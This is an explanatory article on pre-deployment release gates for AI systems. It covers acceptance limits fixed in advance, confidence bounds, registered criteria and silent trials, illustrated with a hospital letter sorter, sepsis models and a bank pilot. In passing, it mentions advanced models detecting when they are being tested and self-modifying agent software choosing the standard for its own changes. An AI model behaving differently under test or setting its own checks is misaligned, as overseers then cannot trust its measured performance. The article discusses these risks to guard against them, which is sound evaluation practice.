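# Release gates for AI systems: using measured thresholds to hold back deployment

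## What a release gate is

A release gate is a decision point in an AI project at which an organisation releases a system, holds it back or restricts its use, according to criteria that it fixed before testing. The criteria are fixed in advance because people who have spent a year building a system and have already seen its test score tend to find the score good enough. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), which covers large firms that use generative AI, complains that internal teams set their thresholds after the fact and leave out their sample sizes.

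A release criterion states in writing what the testers will measure, which cases they will use, and what result permits release. The worst result that still permits release is the acceptance limit. The right limit depends on the decision context, meaning whom the system's output affects, how often, how badly, and what checks follow it. The same model would need different limits for suggesting films and for helping to decide how soon a patient sees a specialist.

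### An example: sorting referral letters

A hypothetical hospital wants an AI system to sort referral letters from family doctors into urgent and routine, which its staff now do by hand. If the system marks a routine letter urgent, it only wastes an early appointment. The hospital has to limit the opposite error, because marking an urgent letter routine can leave someone with a tumour waiting for months.

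The error rate is the share of urgent letters that the system marks routine. If it would mark 12 of every 1,000 urgent letters routine over years of use, the true rate is 1.2%. Nobody can observe that rate in advance, so the testers run the system on 1,000 past letters that senior doctors judged urgent. It marks 10 of them routine, which gives a point estimate (the single value a test produces) of 1%.

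Another thousand letters might have produced 6 errors, or 15. A confidence bound is the edge of the range of true values compatible with the test result at a stated level of confidence. For 10 errors in 1,000 letters, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1.7%. The 95% means that if testers calculated upper bounds this way over many tests, the true error rate would be at or below the bound in at least 95% of them.

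Predictive uncertainty is the uncertainty in the system's prediction for one particular letter, as when it gives a 55% probability that the letter is urgent. It is easy to confuse with uncertainty in the point estimate. Testing on more letters brings the confidence bound closer to the point estimate, but it doesn't make a vague letter clearer. The hospital can refer a vague letter to a person.

A disparity is a difference between groups in error rates or outcomes. Suppose 250 of the test letters concern patients who need an interpreter, and the system gets 4 of these wrong and 6 of the other 750 wrong. The error rates are 1.6% and 0.8%, a disparity of 0.8 percentage points that the overall rate of 1% would hide. With so few errors, the difference could be due to chance, but it could also be the first sign that the system handles one group of patients worse.

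Suppose the hospital has set its acceptance limit at 2%. The upper bound of 1.7% is below the limit, so the system passes on this criterion. If the limit were 1.5%, the point estimate would still be below it, but the data would be compatible with true rates on either side of the limit, so the result would be inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, includes a "manual" outcome alongside "deploy" and "block", which hands inconclusive results to a person.

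A gate can go wrong in two ways. A false release lets through a system that breaks the limit, perhaps because the test letters happened to be easy. In the hospital, urgent patients then wait in the routine queue, and it may take months for anyone to notice a pattern. A false hold keeps back a system that meets the limit. This error is harder to see, since no one investigates harm from a system that never ran, but it can harm patients if staff sorting by hand at the end of a long shift miss more urgent letters than the system would have. A stricter rule makes false releases rarer but false holds more common if the number of test letters stays the same, whereas testing on more letters can reduce both.

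### Where gates fall in a project

The first gate comes before there is anything to test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In its central part, *AI RMF Core* (2023), most users start by "mapping" a system: its purpose, its users, the setting, the likely harms and benefits, and the organisation's own risk tolerance, which NIST leaves each organisation to set. They should then know enough to make what NIST calls an initial go/no-go decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. At this gate, the hospital should ask whether letters are really what delays urgent patients. If the cause is a shortage of clinic appointments, even a perfect letter sorter will not shorten the delay. The criteria at this gate are mostly matters of judgement, but the team can already write down the error that matters and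 the limit it intends to apply.

A second gate follows validation. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, uses the long-standing software engineering distinction between verification and validation. Verification is checking that the team is building the product to its specification, and validation is checking that the product is the right one to build. For an AI system, validation means evaluating the model to make sure that it meets the conditions for deployment. The test on 1,000 letters is part of validation.

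A system that passes that test must still pass a third gate, just before use, which covers what old letters from an archive could not show about live ones. NIST's framework asks organisations to demonstrate performance under conditions similar to those of deployment, show that the remaining risk does not exceed their tolerance, and then decide whether deployment should proceed. *Manage*, a chapter of NIST's playbook for the framework, advises them to weigh the system's risks formally against its benefits when making that decision, and reminds them that AI may not be the right solution. For this gate, the hospital might run the system alongside its staff for a month, with no effect on patients, and compare the two sets of decisions.

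The last kind of gate recurs because a test result applies only to the system that the testers examined. Ali and colleagues describe a system as six parts: the model with its settings, the prompts, the retrieval of documents, the tools, the guardrails, and the people who review its output. The organisation freezes all six for the test, and a change to any of them triggers a new evaluation. Including the people is unusual. If the hospital tested the sorter with a nurse rechecking every letter marked routine, and later moves the nurse elsewhere, it is running an untested system even though the code is the same.

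### Filters and monitoring

Two other safeguards are often confused with gates. One is a filter, which acts on single outputs while the system is running. NIST's playbook suggests such rules, for example to keep recommendations of illicit content away from minors. The hospital could have a rule that any letter mentioning a suspected melanoma goes into the urgent pile, whatever the model's output. A gate applies to the whole system, including any filter. The melanoma rule changes how many urgent letters end up in the wrong pile, so it has to be in place during the test. Otherwise, the measured error rate will be for a system that the hospital does not intend to use.

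Monitoring starts after release. NIST uses the term "drift" for shifts in a system's performance over time and recommends regular monitoring to catch them. For example, a group of family doctors might switch to software that produces letters in a different layout, and the error rate could rise from 1% to 3% even though nobody changed the system. Tests before release can't include those letters because they haven't been written yet. But monitoring finds an error only after a patient has been exposed to it, so it is a poor substitute for the gate. To use the two together, the hospital decides in advance which monitoring results require a new test and who has the authority to switch the system off in the meantime.

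### A gate in use at a bank

Ali and colleagues tried their method on three workflows at an unnamed large international bank. For each measure, the business owner, the model owner and the bank's risk function agree on two thresholds before they see any results. The outer threshold is the minimum for any use, and the inner one is the level at which the bank may scale up without extra controls. A system that misses an outer threshold on any measure is rejected. One that meets all the outer thresholds but misses an inner one gets a conditional release, with closer review or a narrower scope, and a deadline for reaching the inner threshold. A system meets a threshold only if the unfavourable end of its confidence interval does, and a good score on one measure cannot make up for a bad one on another.

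In the workflow with the fullest results, two models drafted sections of credit memos, the documents on which a bank bases a lending decision, and people graded the drafts. Gemini 2.5 made unsupported statements in 1.6% of sentences and Llama 4 in 3.2%, against an inner threshold of 5%. A further step checked each draft against the bank's credit policy. Llama 4 caught 95% of the relevant policy items (its recall) and Gemini 2.5 caught 80%, against an inner threshold of "more than 80%". Applied strictly, that threshold puts Gemini 2.5 just inside the conditional zone. Ali and colleagues call the distinction meaningless without a confidence interval and recommend grading more items.

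They could not calculate the interval because the pilot had not recorded its sample sizes. The pilot also had not recorded how far the graders agreed with one another. The verdicts therefore illustrate the rule but are weak evidence about either model. The more persuasive finding is that writing the thresholds down exposed mistakes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed and that can be found without statistics. For one measure, the share of irrelevant sentences, the supposedly stricter limit was 55% and the looser one 50%. Another workflow was designed to have the model grade its own output for hallucinations.

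### Where the practice comes from

Engineers held reviews of this kind long before AI developers did. NASA's systems engineering handbook divides a project into phases separated by Key Decision Points, where a designated authority decides whether the project is ready for the next phase. A decision to proceed can carry conditions that the project must meet within an agreed time, and a project that fails may go "back to the drawing board". NASA's engineering requirements, *NPR 7123.1D*, include an appendix of entrance and success criteria for the reviews.

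Product developers have long used similar "quality gates". *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to AI, mainly with medical systems in mind. Its gates are placed at design decisions throughout a system's life, and serve largely to organise the information behind each decision and link it to risks and legal requirements. This is a broader use of "gate" than a pass-or-fail decision on release.

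AI adds statistics to the older practice, and Levene and colleagues explain why clearly in the NPL life cycle. The life cycle has three layers. Risk analysis produces a register of what could go wrong, software engineering produces a tested system, and measurement constrains that system with metrics for properties such as fairness and privacy. Work can go back from any layer to another, since a change in one may affect the rest. Levene and colleagues contrast an AI system with a program that sorts numbers into ascending order. The program has one correct answer, and any other answer means a bug. An AI classifier will get some cases wrong even when it works as intended, so its accuracy is a proportion of correct decisions, and one error does not by itself show that the system is unfit. A gate for such a system therefore needs a limit on a rate and a statement of how well the testers know that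 rate. Levene and colleagues call any measurement reported without its uncertainty "incomplete".

Their life cycle is a framework on paper, and they name a trial on real use cases as the next step. They leave much of the detail of the metrics open. The British government has since funded work on measurement, giving £10.5 million in January 2026 for a national centre led by NPL, as Horton (2026) reported in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*.

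In the European Union, testing against limits set beforehand is becoming a legal duty for systems that the EU's AI Act defines as high-risk. Under paragraph 8 of the Act's Article 9, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test such a system before they put it on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Providers therefore cannot choose the threshold after seeing the score. However, Article 9 does not specify a figure. Paragraph 5 requires only that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", so a provider could satisfy the letter of paragraph 8 with a threshold that is far too lax, and the dispute would then be about whether the threshold suited the purpose.

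The duty does not apply yet. Most obligations for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists the start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

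The letter sorter's deadline depends on whether it counts as a medical device. Most AI-enabled medical devices need an assessment by an outside body under EU device law, and that requirement also makes them high-risk under the AI Act, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. If the sorter needs this assessment, its provider has until August 2028 to define the metrics and thresholds required under Article 9 of the AI Act.

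## Stating the claim that the test must support

No test can show that "the letter sorter is safe", because the phrase leaves open which letters it covers, which mistakes count and how many are too many. A release criterion replaces it with a claim that a test could prove wrong. Before anyone sees a result, the hospital has to fix in writing the population, the unit counted, the error that matters, the measure, the source of the test cases, the exact version and configuration of the system, and the human checks around it. Suppose that the hospital receives about 1,000 referral letters a month and that one in ten is urgent. Its criterion could look like this:

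| Item | What the hospital writes down |
|---|---|
| Population | Every letter in which a family doctor refers an adult, including scanned letters and letters about patients who need an interpreter. Staff go on sorting letters about children by hand. |
| Unit counted | One letter. If a doctor writes again about the same problem, only the first letter counts. |
| Error that matters | The system marks a letter routine although the patient needed an appointment within two weeks. Two senior doctors judge the need separately, without seeing the system's output, and a third settles disagreements. |
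| Measure and limit | The share of urgent letters that the system marks routine. The upper 95% confidence bound must be below 2%. The system may also mark no more than 10% of routine letters urgent. |
| Source of test cases | 1,000 urgent and 1,000 routine letters, picked at random from the past 12 months. No patient in the test set may appear in the training data. |
| Version and configuration | The model's version number, its instructions, the score at which it marks a letter urgent, the rule on suspected melanoma, and the software that reads scanned letters. |
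| Human checks | None. Clerks book appointments straight from the system's output, so the test treats that output as final. |

The 2% limit comes from the earlier example, and how to choose it is a separate question. The hospital needs the limit on routine letters because a system that marked every letter urgent would never miss an urgent one but wouldn't sort the letters. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure because, if one letter in ten is urgent, a system that marked every letter routine would be 90% accurate despite missing every urgent one.

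### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warning of sepsis. Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, sells a model that reads a patient's record every few minutes and produces a risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

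AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. For a model that predicts sepsis, it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. If two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 5, 3 and 2, the patient with sepsis scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of patients without sepsis who are flagged, as the alert threshold falls. The area under it equals the same probability.

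In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, pointed out in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), that staff would have to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

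Singh traced the gap to the outcome that Epic had trained the model to predict. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. The two sides had defined sepsis differently, and each figure was fair under its own definition. But a hospital buys the model to detect sepsis before its doctors do, and the higher figure was little evidence of whether the model could do that.

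Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to screen widely, and that a higher one would spare ward doctors and nurses many false alarms. Epic also said that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it, and that in the Michigan data it would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Those 183 patients are a real benefit, though the hospital would have had to handle about 38 alerts for each of them. The threshold argument is weaker, because a higher threshold can only increase the share of cases missed, already 67%, and doesn't change the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. If performance depends so much on each hospital's settings, Epic's own figures could not justify release at any particular hospital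 without a local test.

A later study at the same hospital shows how much the answer depends on the wording of the question. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored the same model three times on 77,582 hospital stays, changing only which predictions counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
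|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients in the study, so an alert was of almost no use. Kamran and colleagues attribute such drops to label leakage, in which a model draws its accuracy from data that clinicians create once they suspect the illness. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal definition. Part of the drop may come from using an earlier cutoff, when the record contains less data, and Kamran and colleagues ran further analyses to allow for this. Even so, a hospital that specified only "AUROC above 0.8 for sepsis"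 could have passed or failed this model depending on the cutoff it chose.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the range was 0.80 to 0.90, so the revision seems to have fixed the original's worst fault. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. All four systems had tuned the model first, so the study does not show how well it works without tuning. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original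 version.

### What the test counts

The sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a tester can evaluate it by stay or by single prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both for the second version, on 31,951 stays. When they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were correct. When they used every prediction separately, the figures were 0.62 and 4%. Evaluating by stay gives better results because a patient with a hundred scores has a hundred chances to cross the threshold. That is reasonable if an alert only adds the patient to a watchlist, but the hospital should count alerts if each one summons a nurse.

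The letter sorter presents the same choice. Suppose the system marks a letter routine, and six weeks later the family doctor writes again, more insistently, and the system marks the second letter urgent. The system found the case if we count by patient, but the criterion counts first letters because the patient lost those six weeks, so the result is an error.

A definition of the population can hide failures just as easily. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and before a blood count was available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The alert caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all sepsis cases if the excluded ones count as missed. The exclusion may well be sensible, since a model can hardly warn of an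 illness that is already present. But a hospital that releases the model will receive those patients too, so its criterion should specify what happens to them, as the sentence about children does in the letter sorter's criterion.

The label, the answer that testers treat as correct, often stands in for something harder to observe. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, a framework for testing clinical AI before deployment, cite a widely used American risk score that predicted health care spending as a substitute for medical need. Black patients with poorer access to care had less spent on them, so the score steered them away from programmes for the patients in greatest need. Testing the score against recorded spending could not have revealed the fault, because it predicted spending well.

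The hospital's senior doctors have to reread letters from both the urgent and the non-urgent piles. The decisions that staff made at the time are already on file, but a test against them would measure agreement with staff, and a system that copied all their mistakes would get a perfect score. Rereading only the urgent pile would leave out the urgent letters that staff missed, which are probably the hardest to recognise. Wong and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this kind in their own study, where the definition of sepsis required cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treated for sepsis could not count as a case. With one urgent letter in ten, the doctors must read about 10,000 letters to find 1,000 urgent ones, which is probably the most expensive part of the criterion.

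### Where the test cases come from

A model can score well on test cases because its training data contained information about them. If two of a cancer patient's letters are in the training data and a third is in the test set, the system may recognise the patient's history without having learned anything about urgency. The hospital therefore keeps all of a patient's letters in the same set. Teams also leak test data more slowly when they try twenty versions of a system on the same 1,000 letters and keep the best. Some of the best version's lead will be luck, which will not recur on new letters. Teams can avoid this by comparing versions on other letters and using the test set only once.

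Test cases held out from training can still differ from the cases a model will handle in use. One example is a set of models that predict postpartum haemorrhage (severe bleeding after childbirth) from information available when a woman is admitted in labour. Their developers trained them on American births from 2002 to 2008, and the best had an AUROC of 0.93 on those data. *External Validation of Postpartum Hemorrhage Prediction Models Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Meyer, Carver and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 5,261 more recent deliveries at one hospital, where the best had an AUROC of 0.57. Staff estimated blood loss in the older data, whereas this hospital measured it. Haemorrhage, defined both times as a loss of at least a litre, affected 4.8% of births in the older data and 25% at the hospital. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the difference in measurement may explain the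 gap.

If so, it does not explain everything. *External Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Hemorrhage* covers 87,662 deliveries at eight hospitals in the north-eastern United States between 2015 and 2024. It used estimated blood loss, as the original data had, and also counted women who needed a transfusion. The AUROC was still only 0.60. Changes in care and record-keeping since 2008 are plausible reasons, although the study cannot separate them. Refitting the model to local data with the same inputs raised the AUROC to 0.75.

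The refitted model still overestimated the risk. AUROC cannot detect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a model doubled every woman's risk, the ranking would stay the same, but a ward that prepares blood for every woman whose risk exceeds 10% would prepare it far too often. A hospital that plans to act on the probabilities therefore needs a criterion for calibration, meaning that among women to whom the model gives a 10% risk, about 10% do bleed severely. Because a refitted model is a new model, the hospital should also test it on deliveries that were not used for refitting. Refitting on local data may not improve a model enough. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, it raised the best AUROC only to 0.64.

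### Settings and people

Both versions of the sepsis model turn a score into an alert at a threshold that the hospital sets, and the same threshold can catch different shares of cases at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A Michigan hospital that copied Emory's setting would catch fewer cases, even though the software and its published AUROC were the same. Using records of 99,492 diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that moving the threshold changed a model's decision for up to 49% of patients. A release criterion that names only "version 2" is therefore too vague, so the letter sorter's criterion also includes the score at which a letter is marked urgent.

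The line on human checks makes clear whether the limit applies to the sorter alone or to the sorter and a nurse together. If the sorter marks 3% of urgent letters routine, and a nurse who rereads the routine pile catches half of them, the sorter alone breaks the 2% limit, but the two together may meet it. Either claim is legitimate, but the hospital has to choose before the test. If it relies on the nurse, it has to test them together, because a nurse who knows that the pile is nearly always right may read it less closely than a nurse reading unsorted letters.

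### Registering the criterion

A written criterion does little good if its owners can rewrite it once they know the score. Suppose the sorter makes 15 errors on the 1,000 urgent letters. The upper bound is then about 2.3%, so the sorter fails. Somebody notices that four of the errors were on scanned letters with blurred text and suggests leaving out all 40 scanned letters, because no system could be expected to read them. That leaves 11 errors in 960 letters, which lowers the upper bound to about 1.9%, and the sorter passes. The argument sounds reasonable, but nobody would have made it if the sorter had passed the first time. The limit is still 2%, which is why the hospital has to register the whole criterion and not just that number.

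Before the test begins, the team registers the criterion by saving it in a file with the program that will calculate the result, and recording the time. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) lists what a gate's record should contain: each measured value next to its threshold, the decision, the identifiers of the model and of the exact state of the code, the time, and signed copies of the evidence. Each file has a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The hospital can also register the hash of its test letters, so that it can later prove that nobody swapped any without having to show the private letters to anyone. It should leave a copy of the record with someone outside the project, since a team that controls its own clock can backdate a file.

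A team can still make changes after registration, and would have to if half the test letters turned out to be duplicates. Catapang asks for a written justification of any change so that readers can judge it for themselves. As Catapang concedes, the method does not prevent an organisation from registering a very lax threshold. The framework is still a design, with no trial results yet.

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) goes further and writes the acceptance tests before the feature they will judge. Soni applied this to software that runs AI agents and can propose changes to its own rules, which creates a risk that the system will end up choosing the standard for its own changes. The most useful idea for other projects is Soni's way of checking the test itself, which pairs each formal safety rule with deliberately broken versions of the system that the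 checker must reject. With little extra work, the hospital could do the same by running its test program on a dummy sorter that marks every letter routine, since a test that the dummy passes must be faulty.

Stating targets in advance also lets readers see when a system falls short of them. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a model for emergency departments whose developers aimed to catch 80% of sepsis patients within an hour of admission, with no more than 15 false alerts a day. On 93,733 later visits, it missed the first target, catching 76.4%, and gave roughly 10 false alerts a day, estimated from the reported rate of 4.7% and the number of visits. The developers concluded that it had performed "adequately". That may be a fair judgement, and the targets were aims rather than conditions for release.

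### Silent trials

Just before release, the system runs alongside staff for a month. This is a silent trial if the hospital hides the system's output from everyone who deals with the patients. Senior doctors would later judge the letters without seeing what the system or the staff had decided.

The silent trial tests the system on information as it arrives. In an archive, a letter is stored with blood results that the family doctor sent two days later, and a careless test may give the system both. In the trial, the system has only the letter on the day it arrives. Live letters also come from current doctors on current forms. A silent trial looks the same to the system as real use, which matters for advanced models that can detect when they are being tested.

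Testing a system silently before release also keeps its alerts from influencing the labels. Wong and colleagues collected their data after the second version had gone live, and they warn that its alerts may have affected the outcome they measured. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the study's definition of sepsis, so the alert partly creates the evidence that it was right. They think the effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old model. They call silent testing of both versions the ideal, but it was not feasible because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that has not yet released its system does not depend on its alerts, so it can test silently.

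A month of live letters, however, would include only about 100 urgent ones. Even if the sorter got all of them right, the upper confidence bound would be about 3%, still above the 2% limit, so the trial cannot replace the test on 1,000 letters. It can reveal a gross failure, such as a live feed that cuts off the second page of every letter, and the hospital should register a rule for that too. For instance, six or more errors in 100 urgent letters could stop the release, since a system exactly at the limit would make that many only about 1.5% of the time. The trial cannot show how people will respond to the system's output, because nobody sees the output during the trial.

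## Setting the acceptable limit for a particular decision

The letter sorter's criterion sets a limit of 2%, which the hospital still has to justify. General guidance will not supply a figure. NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", according to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), because the risk people accept depends on the use. Organisations should follow their sector's rules where these exist and otherwise define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. The framework is being revised, but the changes mentioned in NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), such as removing references to misinformation and climate change, would not add a figure.

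European law leaves the limit just as open. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect the standards now in preparation to cover how providers choose, measure and document accuracy, but to leave the acceptable level to providers and ultimately to enforcement agencies. Standards bodies usually avoid value judgements, and scientists have reached no consensus on acceptable error rates.

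The hospital therefore has to set its own limit. It can borrow one, compare the system with its staff, work back from the harm errors would cause, or ask experts and patients what they would accept.

### Borrowing a precedent

If a regulator or professional body has already set a limit for the same decision, the hospital should normally use it. Nobody can then suspect the hospital of tailoring the limit to its own system, and other hospitals can compare their results. But such limits are rare, so teams often borrow them from other fields.

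*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) defends the margin in its tests of a detection model partly by comparing it with the margins in three large clinical trials. One of them, CAP-IT, tested lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin in children with pneumonia, and allowed the lighter treatment to do up to 8 percentage points worse. That may be reasonable when using less of an antibiotic is itself a benefit. For referral letters, an 8-point margin would allow up to 800 more missed patients per 10,000 urgent patients. The comparison with medicine supports the statistical procedure, which is standard, but gives little guidance on how large the margin should be.

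*CrownGen* (2025) handled a poor precedent more carefully. It compared AI-assisted dental crowns with manually designed ones on 26 cases, which readers scored from 1 to 3. Earlier dental trials had commonly allowed differences of 10 to 15 percentage points, but they had measured other things, so *CrownGen* set a stricter limit of 5 points, or 0.1 on its scale. A stricter limit makes sense when a precedent fits badly, but 5 points is still a guess about how much worse a crown can be before a patient minds.

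A professional standard can also be higher than many of the profession's own members achieve. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, 26 radiologists sat ten mock versions of one part of a British fellowship exam, which takes about nine correct answers in ten to pass. The average radiologist passed four of the ten, and nobody passed them all. The radiologists rated the mocks as slightly harder than the real exam. Even so, a hospital that uses the pass mark as its limit for AI should know that many of its own radiologists might miss it, though it may have good reasons to set the limit there.

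### Comparing the system with staff

Suppose the sorter will also serve seven neighbouring hospitals, and the eight together receive about 10,000 urgent letters a year. The test letters must then come from all eight. Staff now miss 3% of the urgent letters, or about 300 a year. The hospital decides that the sorter may miss at most 2%, or about 200 a year.

Starting from the staff's error rate takes into account that 300 patients a year will still end up in the wrong queue if the hospital rejects the sorter. But a limit set this way can be too lenient if current practice is poor. If staff missed 15% of urgent letters, a sorter that missed 14% would be an improvement but still a bad system.

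Sometimes a new system only has to be about as good as the old one, because it is cheaper or faster. Testers can then use a non-inferiority test, which *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out for prediction models. Let d be the new system's performance minus the old one's, and let Δ be a margin fixed in advance. Testers first assume that the new system is unacceptably worse (d ≤ −Δ), and it passes only if the data are inconsistent with that assumption. Staff catch 97% of urgent letters, so with a margin of half a percentage point, testers would need evidence that the sorter catches more than 96.5%. The starting assumption matters because a test that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect one.

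MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, shows how well this approach can work. Women received either the standard reading by two radiologists or a reading supported by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim results for 80,033 of them. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a ratio of 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5). Since the interval starts at 1.0, a fall in detection is unlikely. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises later results, in which AI reduced reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds and include those that screening missed, were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. A system that saves this much work is an improvement even if it only matches standard reading, and the trial could establish that it did no worse without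 anyone having to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable.

The hospital's 2% limit is stricter because it requires an improvement of a full point. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use screening for melanoma, a skin cancer, to explain when a stricter limit makes sense. They argue that an AI system that replaces dermatologists' yearly checks of high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologists, while one that only supplements ordinary visits to a family doctor could be useful even if it performs less well. They add that people may find an AI system's decisions harder to contest, which is another reason to set a stricter limit. The stricter limit suits the sorter because it replaces staff and clerks act directly on its output.

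The comparison also depends on which people the hospital chooses. In the study of mock exams, the best radiologist got 92% of 300 X-rays right and the worst 75%, so "as good as a radiologist" could mean an error rate anywhere from 8% to 25%. The hospital should compare the sorter with the staff who sort the letters, including those at the end of a long shift, because it would replace all of them. The best clerks are still worth studying, because if one misses only 1%, training the others might help patients more than buying software.

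The acceptable limit also depends on the tools staff already have. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* found that AI alone missed 4.09% of brain bleeds, while radiologists who could see the AI's output missed 1.09%. AI alone also gave false alarms on 12.65% of scans without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists. A hospital whose radiologists already use such a tool should compare unsupervised AI with radiologists using the tool, because that is the care it would replace.

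Once the hospital has a baseline, it still needs a margin, and teams often choose one for convenience. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares decision models, acknowledges that it uses a 2-point margin because a test on 2,000 items measures an accuracy near 95% only to within about a point either way. It recommends a smaller margin when a wrong action is much worse than a review. For the hospital, 2 points is 200 patients, which is the total number it is willing to miss.

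Halving the margin generally quadruples the number of cases a test needs. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) settles on a margin of 0.05 in AUROC partly because of this steep growth. The senior doctors, who already have to read 10,000 letters to find 1,000 urgent ones, would have to read 40,000 if the margin were halved. That workload is a good reason to admit that the test cannot detect a small difference, but not to treat the difference as harmless.

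Margins can also add up. If the hospital compares each new version of the sorter with the previous one and allows the miss rate to rise by half a percentage point, four updates could take it from 2% to 4% without any version failing. Comparing every version with the same fixed figure prevents this.

The 3% figure for staff is an estimate. If it came from 1,000 urgent letters, of which staff had marked 30 routine, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.0% to 4.3%. At the low end, a sorter that just met the 2% limit would be no better than staff. If the hospital had defined its limit as "a third fewer misses than staff", the limit could be anywhere from about 1.35% to 2.85%. The hospital can reduce this problem by comparing staff and sorter on the same letters, so that an unusually hard or easy batch affects both.

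### Working back from harm

The hospital's board can discuss the limit more sensibly as a number of people than as a percentage. At one hospital with 1,200 urgent letters a year, 2% is 24 missed patients, and across all eight hospitals it is 200. If doctors expect one missed patient in ten to suffer serious harm, the present system seriously harms 30 people a year across the eight hospitals, and a sorter at the limit would seriously harm 20. The board can also see the harm from a false hold, since each month of delay in deploying the sorter means about eight more missed patients.

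The same arithmetic shows why the limit isn't zero. The hospitals can catch more urgent letters by lowering the score at which the sorter marks a letter urgent, but more routine letters will then take early appointments. With one letter in ten urgent, the eight hospitals receive about 90,000 routine letters a year. If cutting the miss rate from 2% to 1% meant marking another 5% of the routine letters urgent, the hospitals would use 4,500 early appointments to catch 100 more urgent patients, or 45 appointments for each. Some of those appointments would otherwise have gone to other urgent patients. In *Framing Risk*, NIST similarly warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive.

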